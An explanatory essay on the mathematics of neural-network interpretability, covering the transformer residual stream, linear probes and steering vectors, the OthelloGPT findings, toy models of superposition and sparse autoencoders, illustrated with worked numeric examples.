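# The mathematical traditions behind neural network interpretability, and the problems each made tractable

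## What interpretability studies and what a branch of mathematics supplies

Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks compute and why they respond as they do. A neural network uses a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations, mostly multiplication and addition, to turn an input such as a sentence into an output such as a guess at the next word. The output also depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers write a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data, so nobody picks the weights by hand or designs the abilities that result. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

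Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that looks for the internal computations behind a network's behaviour. Most of its concepts come from older branches of mathematics: linear algebra, geometry, topology, information theory, combinatorics and causal inference. Each makes some questions about a network easy to ask and others hard to notice. Telling these questions apart requires a rough understanding of the network.

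### One question through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent text as a row of vectors and update those vectors layer by layer. For example, a researcher might ask Llama-3.1-8B, a publicly downloadable Meta model with about eight billion weights, "What day is three days after Friday?"

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 128,000. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) confirmed that each weekday name is a single token in this model. The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of 4,096 numbers. (The vocabulary size and vector length come from Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).) At this point the vector for "Friday" is the same in every sentence.

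The vectors now pass through 32 layers. A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a block of neurons known as the MLP, and each part adds its result to the vector already there. Write $h_{\ell-1}$ for the vectors that enter layer $\ell$. Leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

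The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described it as a communication channel between all the layers. A lot of later work relies on the stream being a sum, because a sum can be split into separate contributions.

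Attention heads move information between positions. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 of them in each layer. For every position $t$, a head computes a weight for each position $s$ up to and including $t$:

$$A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Here $q_t$ and $k_s$ are short vectors of length $d_{\text{head}}$ that the head derives from the residual stream at the two positions, and softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The head then takes information from the positions with high attention weights and adds it to the stream at $t$, which is how information about "Friday" can reach the end of the sentence. Separate sets of learned parameters determine where the head takes information from and what it takes, so these are separate questions.

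The MLP works on each position by itself. It consists of neurons, 14,336 per layer in this model. Each neuron has two input vectors, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and one output vector, $d_i$. It computes a single number,

$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot h)\,(u_i \cdot h),$$

and adds $a_i d_i$ to the residual stream. SiLU is a curve that lets large positive numbers through almost unchanged and flattens large negative ones to nearly zero. Without a bend of this sort somewhere, the MLP could only stretch and rotate its input.

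After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to score every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. If the model predicts well, "Monday" gets one of the highest probabilities.

Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input (the residual stream, the head outputs, the $a_i$). They change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

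In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) worked out much of what these steps do for questions of this kind. They mainly used interventions, in which they set an internal quantity to a chosen value, let the run continue, and checked how the output changed. By layer 15, the attention heads have copied the offset, "three", to the last position. Just before the MLP of layer 18, the researchers could swap in a different day or offset and get the matching answer more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, the swaps no longer worked cleanly, which suggests that the two inputs had merged into a result.

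That result was an ordinary sum. For "six months after August", the model computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. They did not analyse how the later layers make the conversion, and they studied only this one model.

### Why having every number is not enough

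Anyone with the model file can list all eight billion weights, record every activation in this walk-through and repeat the calculation exactly. That record is, in one sense, a complete account of why the model answered "Monday", but it is several billion multiplications long and doesn't help predict what the model would do with a different question.

Behaviour alone is also a poor guide to what a model computes. Llama-3.1-8B gets 92% of the weekday questions right when the offset is a week or less, but fails at explicit arithmetic modulo 7, which is the same problem in other words. It also gets many questions about months wrong. For those failures, Feucht and colleagues moved the internal result into an addition prompt and recovered the correct sum in 63% of interventions. On "twenty months after October", for instance, the model could reach 30 and then fail to turn 30 into a month, which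 can't be inferred from the wrong answer alone.

A useful explanation has to identify parts larger than a single multiplication and describe what they do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into decomposing the network, describing the parts and testing the descriptions. Even decomposition is difficult, because the architecture's named components do not reliably make good units of explanation. Many neurons appear to respond to several unrelated things (researchers call them polysemantic), attention heads have the same problem, and whole layers are too coarse.

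Two other candidates for the parts, features and circuits, have become standard vocabulary. A feature is a property of the input that researchers say a network represents, such as "this token names a weekday". *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a function from inputs to one or more numbers, whereas Barez and colleagues use the word for the geometric structure inside the network that corresponds to a concept and affects behaviour associated with it. The difference matters when counting features, because properties of the text and structures in the activations need not match one to one. A circuit is a part of the network that is claimed to carry out an identifiable computation. Formally, it is a subgraph, meaning some of the nodes and arrows from a graph in which the nodes are the network's components and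 the arrows show how information flows between them.

Questions about these parts fall into three groups, which call for different evidence.

- Questions about activations ask what the network holds at some point during a run. "Does the residual stream at the last position record the day?" is one. The answer covers the inputs that somebody tried.
- Questions about weights ask what the fixed machinery does with whatever arrives. Feucht and colleagues asked one when they compared the output vectors $d_i$ of the layer-18 neurons with the directions that carry the sum. In principle an answer can cover inputs that nobody has tried.
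- Questions about training ask why the procedure produced this machinery and no other. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, cite work that traces the internal arrangement of the weekdays to statistical patterns in the training text.

Most of the methods borrowed from mathematics address activations.

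### What a tradition brings with it

For interpretability, a mathematical tradition is a branch of mathematics together with four things researchers take from it: an object to look for, operations to perform on it, a standard of success, and a rule for what to discard as noise.

Persistent homology, a method from topology, clearly illustrates all four. The objects are separate pieces, loops and hollow spaces in a cloud of points. The operation is to link points that lie within some distance of each other, increase the distance gradually, and record when each loop or hollow appears and when it fills in. Success means finding features that last over a wide range of distances, and the method discards short-lived ones. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) applies this procedure to attention patterns, treating each head's table of weights as one point in the cloud, and explicitly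 states that persistent features indicate genuine structure and short-lived ones indicate noise. This rule is sensible for noisy measurements of a physical shape, but it is less clearly suited to a network, because training does not prevent a network from relying on a small loop.

Standards of success differ just as much. A topologist may be satisfied with finding a loop that persists. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the field by a standard closer to causal inference: its explanations must concern the model's internals and what is really there, describe causal mechanisms, and be falsifiable. By that standard, a persistent loop explains nothing until someone shows that it affects the model's output. Two groups can therefore agree on every measurement of the same activations and still disagree about whether either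 has explained anything.

The discarding rule gets the least discussion, probably because researchers apply it before they have any results. A common method from linear algebra keeps only the few directions along which activations vary most across a chosen set of prompts. For weekdays, those directions form a plane in which the days are neatly arranged. Gupta and colleagues found that information about the time of day lies almost entirely outside this plane, so anyone who studied only the plane would have discarded nearly all of that information before starting the analysis.

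### When a question is tractable

Mathematical traditions spread partly because they make questions tractable. A question is tractable here if researchers can state it exactly, compute an answer at the size of a real network, and check that answer against evidence. A question can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others.

The smallest circuit behind an ability can be defined exactly, as the smallest subgraph of the network that keeps performance on a given task above a chosen threshold, but it is hard to compute. Even if we count only whole heads and whole MLPs, Llama-3.1-8B has 1,056 components and so more than $10^{317}$ possible selections. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) cites a proof that this search is intractable, which the number of selections alone doesn't show, because algorithms can sometimes avoid checking most candidates.

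Researchers can test whether a proposed circuit is sufficient by disabling everything outside it and running the task. Showing that it is the smallest such circuit is harder, because they have to rule out every smaller candidate. They therefore use approximate searches, which can finish, but the resulting circuits can change a good deal with the choice of performance measure and threshold, making it less clear what counts as a right answer.

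### The days of the week in six vocabularies

The weekdays inside a language model have attracted several traditions at once, which makes them a convenient place to compare how each one talks.

- As directions: the difference between the average activation for Tuesday and the average for Friday is a direction, and Wurgaft and colleagues could change a model's answer from one day to the other by moving its activation along it.
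- As a circle: the seven averages lie in calendar order around a circle, as Engels and colleagues found.
- As a loop: joined up in order, the days form a closed path around one hole, which no amount of bending or stretching removes, and *Hidden Holes* (2024) counts holes of this type in language models' activations.
- As bits: however one rotates the axes of the circle's plane, each coordinate still carries some information about the other, which Engels and colleagues took as evidence that the circle is more than two independent features side by side.
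- As a code: 15 of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18 write strongly to the part of the residual stream that holds the weekday result, and they belong to groups that each track the sum's remainder on division by a particular number, such as 2, 5 or 10.
- As a cause: replace the part of the activation that carries the starting day with its counterpart from another prompt, and the answer changes to the one the calendar requires.

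These six descriptions apply to different places in the network, and some would still hold if others turned out to be false. The circle, for example, is found at the position of the weekday token. Engels and colleagues showed that changing it there, in early layers, shifts the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, and they concluded that the circle was the basic unit of the computation. A natural guess is that the model gets from Friday to Monday by moving three steps around the circle.

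Feucht and colleagues looked for the circle at the last position, where the addition takes place, and could not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, although the answer begins to form by layer 18. The two results are compatible if the circle supplies the identity of the day and a general-purpose adder does the addition, which seems the most likely explanation for Llama-3.1-8B. But a researcher who had only the geometry would have had good reason to explain the arithmetic incorrectly.

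The claim that the days form a loop is even less certain. Seven points form a loop only if someone chooses to connect neighbouring points, and Gupta and colleagues report that the days function in the model more like seven separate states than like points on a continuous ring.

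## Linear algebra: concepts as directions

Most everyday interpretability tools work with directions, such as the one that separates Tuesday from Friday. A direction takes less mathematics to describe than the circle or the loop. An activation made of $d$ numbers is a point in $d$-dimensional space. A direction is a way of moving through that space, and any vector pointing that way can represent it, whatever its length.

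The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

$$a \cdot b = a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + \dots + a_d b_d$$

The dot product of two vectors is zero when they are at right angles, or orthogonal. Dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on their directions. The projection of an activation $h$ onto a direction $w$ is the part of $h$ along $w$, $\frac{h \cdot w}{w \cdot w}\,w$. Subtracting this projection from $h$ leaves a vector orthogonal to $w$, and researchers often try to delete a concept this way.

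The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which every feature a network uses has a direction, from a weak form, in which some do. A single feature without a direction refutes the strong form, and a common counterexample is the days of the week, which some networks represent as points on a circle. The weak form is hard to refute because it allows such exceptions.

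### Reading a concept and changing it

Suppose a toy model has activations of only three numbers, and holds these just before it produces each of five words:

| Next word | Activation $h$ | $h \cdot w$ |
|---|---|---|
| king | (3, 1, 2) | 0 |
| queen | (4, 2, 2) | 0 |
| roi | (5, 1, 3) | 1 |
| reine | (6, 2, 3) | 1 |
| Roi | (5, 2, 2) | 1 |

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from activations. A linear probe consists of a vector of weights and a threshold. Here the weights $w = (1, -1, -1)$ separate French from English. The word "queen" scores 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, and "reine" scores 6 − 2 − 3 = 1. The third number alone would separate the first four words by language, but it fails on "Roi" because capital letters change it too.

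A steering vector that changes English to French is the difference between a French activation and its English counterpart, (5, 1, 3) − (3, 1, 2) = (2, 0, 1). Adding it to the activation for "queen" gives (6, 2, 3), the activation for "reine". With a real model, researchers average the difference over many pairs of examples and multiply it by a strength they choose.

Using the French probe as a steering vector can change other concepts as well as French. Adding the probe, (1, −1, −1), to "queen" gives (5, 1, 1) and raises the French score to 3. But it also disrupts gender. A gender probe with weights (−1, 2, 2) gives 3 for the male words in the table and 4 for the female ones, but −1 for this new activation. A probe's score must not depend on other concepts, while adding a steering vector must leave those concepts unchanged. In this example, the vectors that meet these two requirements have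 a cosine of only 0.26.

### Attention heads as two matrices

Linear algebra also gives access to the weights, because most of what an attention head does is multiply vectors by matrices. Each head has four. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce the query and key vectors, $W_V$ extracts information from the source position, and $W_O$ writes it into the residual stream at the destination. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these matrices only ever act in pairs. Leaving out the scaling, the attention score between destination $t$ and source $s$ is

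$$q_t \cdot k_s = (W_Q x_t)^\top (W_K x_s) = x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K,$$

and the head adds this to the stream at $t$:

$$\sum_s A_{t,s}\, W_{OV}\, x_s, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

In an attention head, the QK matrix determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV matrix determines what it copies from them. The only non-linear step is the softmax, which affects only the attention pattern. If a researcher records the pattern and holds it fixed, the head's output is a linear function of its input.

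The products are also more meaningful than the separate matrices. If we multiply $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix $\Lambda$ and $W_K$ by the inverse transpose of $\Lambda$, the query and key vectors change but $W_{QK}$ stays the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that the cosine between two query vectors depends on which of these equivalent sets of weights we use, since another set with identical outputs can give a different cosine.

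Elhage and colleagues applied this to small transformers with attention layers and no MLPs. In a one-layer model, they turned each matrix into a table over pairs of tokens by multiplying it by the model's input and output vectors for tokens. One table shows how strongly each token attends to each other token, and the other shows how much attending to a token raises the score of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but anyone can look one up without running the model.

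The tables also predict mistakes. A head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the QK table links "keep" to "in" and "at", the OV table links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and neither table links all three words.

Induction heads were the most important discovery of this kind. An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before: if "Ada Lovelace" occurred earlier in the text and the current token is "Ada", it raises the probability of "Lovelace". It needs two layers, and works like this:

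1. A head in the first layer copies information about each token one position forward, so the position of "Lovelace" also holds a record that the previous token was "Ada".
2. The QK matrix of a second-layer head matches the current "Ada" against that record, so the head attends to "Lovelace".
3. The OV matrix of the same head copies "Lovelace" into the prediction.

If this account is right, the matrix products that control matching and copying should each map tokens roughly to themselves. Elhage and colleagues tested this with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, and that number is the eigenvalue. In the copying table, a positive eigenvalue means that some group of tokens raises its own probability. The induction heads had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. They also worked on repeated strings of random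 tokens, where ordinary word statistics can't help predict the next token. The test isn't conclusive, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens it should copy.

The bigger limitation is the absence of MLPs, which hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer. Because MLPs are nonlinear, they can't be reduced to a single product of matrices.

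### Othello and the choice of concept

An early test of whether networks represent concepts as directions used the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and capture discs by flipping them. OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer, learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves without receiving the rules or a picture of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) showed that a small non-linear network could recover the state of the board from OthelloGPT's activations. Linear probes did poorly, which looked like evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

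In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same model with different labels. The probes classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player to move.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0% |
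| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of a square at that stage of the game scores 61.8%, and the linear probe for colours initially did barely better than that. A disc is black if it is mine and I play black, or if it is yours and you play black. Given one direction for "mine" and another for whose turn it is, no weighted sum of the two separates black discs from white ones. A non-linear probe can learn to combine them, which explains the gap between the two probes.

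Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses these directions. They added the vector for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream to flip a disc, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 from an earlier, more complicated method.

The linear representation of the board also made the weights easier to interpret. The researchers multiplied each move's embedding by the value and output matrices of the first-layer heads and compared the result with the direction for "empty". The average cosine was −0.86, so the output of these heads means something very close to "this square has been played". Late in the game, however, the model often arrived at the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable, so the board representation is not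 the whole mechanism.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same advantage for "mine" and "yours", and its linear probe succeeded even on a single-layer model. So a linear probe may fail because of the concept the researcher chose, and the network may still represent a closely related concept linearly.

### Three meanings of "linear"

The Othello experiments used "linear" in two senses, since a linear probe read the board and adding a vector changed it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three:

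- **Subspace:** pairs of words that differ in one concept differ by parallel vectors, so "queen" minus "king" points the same way as "woman" minus "man".
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept.
- **Intervention:** adding a steering vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They connected the three at the very end of the network. Write $\lambda(x)$ for the final vector that the model computes from the text $x$, and $\gamma(y)$ for the output vector of token $y$. The model gives $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y))$, and therefore

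$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

The difference between two output vectors is therefore a probe for gender that needs no training. If all such differences are parallel, one probe works for every pair, which connects the subspace sense to the measurement sense.

To analyze intervention, Park and colleagues first define two concepts as causally separable if they can vary independently. Language and gender are separable because "king" can change to "queen" (gender), "roi" (language) or "reine" (both). English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't change in both ways at once. The researchers proved that a concept's steering vector has a positive dot product with its own probe and a zero dot product with the probe of every separable concept. In the toy model, the steering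 vector for French, (2, 0, 1), has a dot product of 1 with the French probe and 0 with the gender probe.

To get from the probe to the steering vector, one needs an inner product, which is a generalised dot product $\langle a, b \rangle = a^\top M b$ in which the matrix $M$ determines lengths and angles. Training doesn't supply one. If we transform all the output vectors by an invertible matrix $A$ and all the $\lambda(x)$ by its inverse transpose, every probability stays the same but the angles between concepts change. Park and colleagues therefore added a requirement, that separable concepts should be orthogonal, and called any inner product that meets it a causal inner product. They proved that multiplying a probe by the matrix $M$ of such an inner product gives the steering vector for the same concept. For the toy model, a matrix that does this is

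$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & -1 \\ 2 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which turns the French probe (1, −1, −1) into (2, 0, 1).

To estimate $M$ for a real model, they assumed that the language of a word picked at random from the vocabulary reveals little about its gender, and likewise for other separable concepts. Several matrices are consistent with this assumption. For simplicity, they chose $M = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors.

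Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a Meta model with seven billion weights. For 26 of them, the differences within word pairs for the concept aligned with its average direction much better than differences within random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. They could also steer the model's output. The most likely next word after "Long live the" was originally "king", but adding enough of the gender vector changed it to "queen" and moved "king" out of the top five.

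Most of those concepts came from BATS, a large collection of word analogies on which earlier methods had done badly. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, scored about 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on BATS. Park and colleagues used different models and a different standard. They only tested whether differences align better than chance, whereas solving an analogy requires the vector arithmetic to land closer to the right word than to any other. Concepts can have directions in their sense and still be too noisy for exact arithmetic.

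The evidence for orthogonality is weaker. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of around $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions, so almost any two unrelated vectors will look orthogonal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues similarly that the orthogonality Park and colleagues observed appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Lee and colleagues note that rescaling by the covariance can itself produce near-orthogonality.

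This objection doesn't apply to the alignment of the word pairs, which was compared with a random baseline. The rescaling also has some independent support. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a method for learning features from output vectors found nothing meaningful without it.

A separate problem is that the proofs cover only the last layer, where the vector goes straight into the softmax. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address intermediate layers, yet most probing and steering is done on those layers and often works best there. In one 28-layer model that Lee and colleagues cite, both were most effective at layer 15. Researchers still don't know why the middle layers appear more linear than the layer the proofs cover.

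Evidence for one of the three senses therefore doesn't automatically support the others. Yao and colleagues describe the hypothesis as a family of claims, and give an example from research on refusal, when a chat model declines a request. Researchers added a vector to activations, where its length matters, and also projected the same vector out of activations, where only its direction matters. Both interventions worked, but they support different claims about what "the refusal direction" is.

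### Why concepts should be linear at all

Because a transformer as a whole is so non-linear, the success of such simple methods needs explaining. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) offers one possible explanation, attributing linear structure to next-word prediction combined with the implicit bias of gradient descent. Implicit bias is the tendency of the usual training procedure to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. This analysis, too, applies to the last layer.

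The training text also affects whether a model represents something linearly. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that relations tend to be linear when their two members often occur together, as countries and their capitals do, but not when the pairings are rarer, as with companies and their chief executives. A direction for truth might form in a similar way. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes experiments on synthetic data in which one emerged simply because true statements tend to appear near other true statements.

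In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue from the model's architecture. The OV matrices and the final output matrix are linear, so any information that later parts of the model get through them must be available to a linear readout. If the readout computes $w \cdot h$, two contexts that call for the same value must agree on $w \cdot h$ but may differ in any direction orthogonal to $w$. From this, they derive that the relevant information lies in the same subspace in every context.

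Under the theorem's definition, something is a feature only if a linear readout can recover it, so the theorem proves less than it first appears to. It doesn't rule out features that the model uses in other ways, and Saurez and colleagues exclude those that work through non-linear gating, such as choosing where to attend.

Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a small MLP. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. Runs from other random starting points developed representations that a linear probe could read. At least on this task, a network can solve the problem without linear structure when later layers don't require it, although it sometimes develops that structure anyway.

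### When steering fails

Steering adds the same vector for every input, so it should work best when the behaviour corresponds to a single direction. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The steering vector for each was the average difference between activations for answers that show the behaviour and answers that don't. Earlier work had found that this method works well for some of these behaviours and badly for others, and that even a vector that works on average can push individual answers the wrong way.

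Two measurements predicted which behaviours could be steered reliably: how closely the individual activation differences pointed in the same direction as their average, and how well the two groups of activations separated along that direction. Researchers can compute both from the training examples before steering. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

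Braun also found that seven ways of wording the training prompts for the same behaviour gave vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well. This complicates the idea that each concept has one true direction.

What a direction represents can also change. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* reports that when a model's answers on a topic change during a chat, its linear representation of questions on that topic can flip. This happens even when researchers replay a fictional conversation as though the model had produced it. A probe fitted on short prompts could therefore give the opposite reading later in a long exchange, which is a serious weakness if the probe is used as a monitor.

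### A hypothesis about one feature at a time

With so many exceptions, Lee and colleagues argue that "Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. A defender of the weak form can answer any counterexample by replying that this wasn't one of the features in question. They propose to test the hypothesis only for a named model $M$, layer $l$, feature $f$ and dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The feature is linearly represented there if some weights $W$ and $b$ keep the average prediction error within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ set in advance:

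$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,\mathrm{error}\big(W h^{(l)}(x) + b,\; f(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Whether a model uses a linear representation is a separate claim from whether it has one, and testing it requires an intervention. In OthelloGPT, on games of random legal moves, the evidence supports both claims for "mine" and "yours". In the same layers and games, the model has no linear representation of "black" and "white" at any reasonable tolerance.

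The measure of error also has to be chosen carefully. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) constructs a representation that should be a sum of two concepts but contains no information about one of them. Its $R^2$, a standard measure of linear fit, is still 0.991 out of 1, because the other concept accounts for nearly all the variation. Rescaling the representation so that every direction varies equally lowers the score to 0.564.

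## Sparse coding: more concepts than neurons, and the return to neurons

Probes and steering vectors start from a concept that somebody has already named and collected examples of, so they don't help with concepts nobody has thought to look for. A large language model presumably has many of those. The alternative, examining the network's own neurons to see what each one responds to, looked hopeless in 2023 because a single neuron could respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

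The standard explanation for such polysemantic neurons comes from an argument that also recommends a cure:

1. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons or dimensions.
2. Only a few of those concepts are active on any one input.
3. Training therefore packs the concepts into overlapping directions, because the overlaps rarely cause trouble. Researchers call this superposition.
4. Each neuron then takes part in many concepts, so nobody can read neurons one at a time.
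5. To recover the concepts, researchers have to learn a sparse dictionary, which is a long list of directions chosen so that any activation is roughly a sum of a few of them.

Much of the field accepted this argument and worked on dictionaries for several years. By the end of 2026, the claim that neurons are unreadable was in serious doubt.

### Five concepts in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that superposition can happen by training very small networks on artificial data. A network receives a list $x$ of feature values, compresses it into a shorter list $h = Wx$, and tries to reconstruct the original:

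$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The column $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and the network uses the same directions for storing and for reading. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

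When a model stores five equally important features in two dimensions, and each feature is active 5% of the time, training arranges the five feature directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a cosine of 0.309, and non-neighbouring directions are 144° apart, with a cosine of −0.809.

Suppose only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. A readout that takes dot products with the five directions gives a correct 1 for feature 1, but also a false 0.309 for each neighbour. A threshold can remove the false readings:

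| Step | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions of length 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| Directions of length 1.203 | 1.447 | 0.447 | −1.171 | −1.171 | 0.447 |
| Add a bias of −0.447 | 1 | 0 | −1.618 | −1.618 | 0 |
| Apply ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The longer directions make up for what the bias subtracts from the correct reading. Negative overlaps are harmless when only one feature is active, since ReLU removes them anyway.

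The threshold reduces a feature value of 0.5 to 0.276, and any value below 0.309 to 0. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained used only a slight negative bias. The output is badly wrong when two features that aren't neighbours are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1, the output is 0 for both of them and 0.447 for feature 2, which is inactive. But when each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more are active together on only about 2% of inputs, so the network gains more from storing all five than it loses to these errors.

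Storing more features than dimensions requires both sparsity and the non-linear step. When features are active most of the time, the trained model represents the two most important ones at right angles and leaves out the rest. Without the ReLU, storing extra features never lowers the loss, however rarely the features are active.

Elhage and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a larger network with 400 features and 30 dimensions. As features became rarer, the average number of dimensions per feature fell below one. It stayed at one half over a wide range of sparsity, with features stored in pairs that point in opposite directions. (In the pentagon, each feature has two fifths of a dimension.) The researchers expected superposition to occur in real networks but were much less sure about the regular geometric shapes.

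The pentagon also illustrates the claim about unreadable neurons. The first of the two stored numbers responds to all five features, with strengths 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309, so someone who looked only at this number would see five unrelated features mixed together.

### From compressed sensing to the visual cortex

The mathematics behind this is older than its use on language models. Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering a long list of numbers from a short list of measurements when most of the numbers are zero. If a list has $n$ entries and at most $k$ of them are non-zero, the number of measurements $m$ has to be at least on the order of

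$$k \log(n/k).$$

For a million features with 100 active at once, this comes to about 920, ignoring a constant factor. That is well below the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, so the estimate doesn't rule out packing a million features into it.

This bound is better read as a limit on superposition than as a prediction of how much a network will achieve, because compressed-sensing algorithms can use any amount of computation to recover the list, while the toy network has only one matrix multiplication and one ReLU.

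Compressed sensing also assumes that the measurement matrix is known. In a trained network, nobody knows the features' directions. Sparse coding, also called dictionary learning, is the harder problem of learning both the directions and the sparse values from examples.

Much of the early work on sparse coding came from visual neuroscience. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a dictionary for small patches of natural photographs. Its elements looked like short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to.

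Elhage and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers reversed the roles in sparse coding. In neuroscience, the neurons are the sparse code that describes a tangled image. Interpretability researchers instead treat the neurons as tangled and use a second model to supply the code. The debate among researchers in 2026 was roughly about whether this reversal was necessary.

### Learning a dictionary

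A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on another network's activations. For an activation $h$, it computes a value $f_i$ for each dictionary entry and then adds up the corresponding directions $v_i$:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (h - b) + c_i\big), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i f_i\, v_i$$

The vectors $e_i$ and $v_i$ and the offsets $b$ and $c_i$ come from training, which minimises

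$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises large values and pushes most of them to exactly zero. Researchers choose $\lambda$ to set the balance between the two terms. The directions $v_i$ have length 1 because training could otherwise shrink every $f_i$ and lengthen the directions to compensate. The ReLU and the offset $c_i$ do the same job as the threshold in the pentagon.

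Researchers usually call the dictionary entries "features", which makes it easy to confuse them with properties of the text. They are dictionary features here.

Bricken and colleagues chose an autoencoder over more powerful sparse coding methods, partly because it could handle billions of examples and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover information the network can't access. An autoencoder has roughly the same computing power as an MLP layer, so the next part of the network could plausibly decode whatever the autoencoder can.

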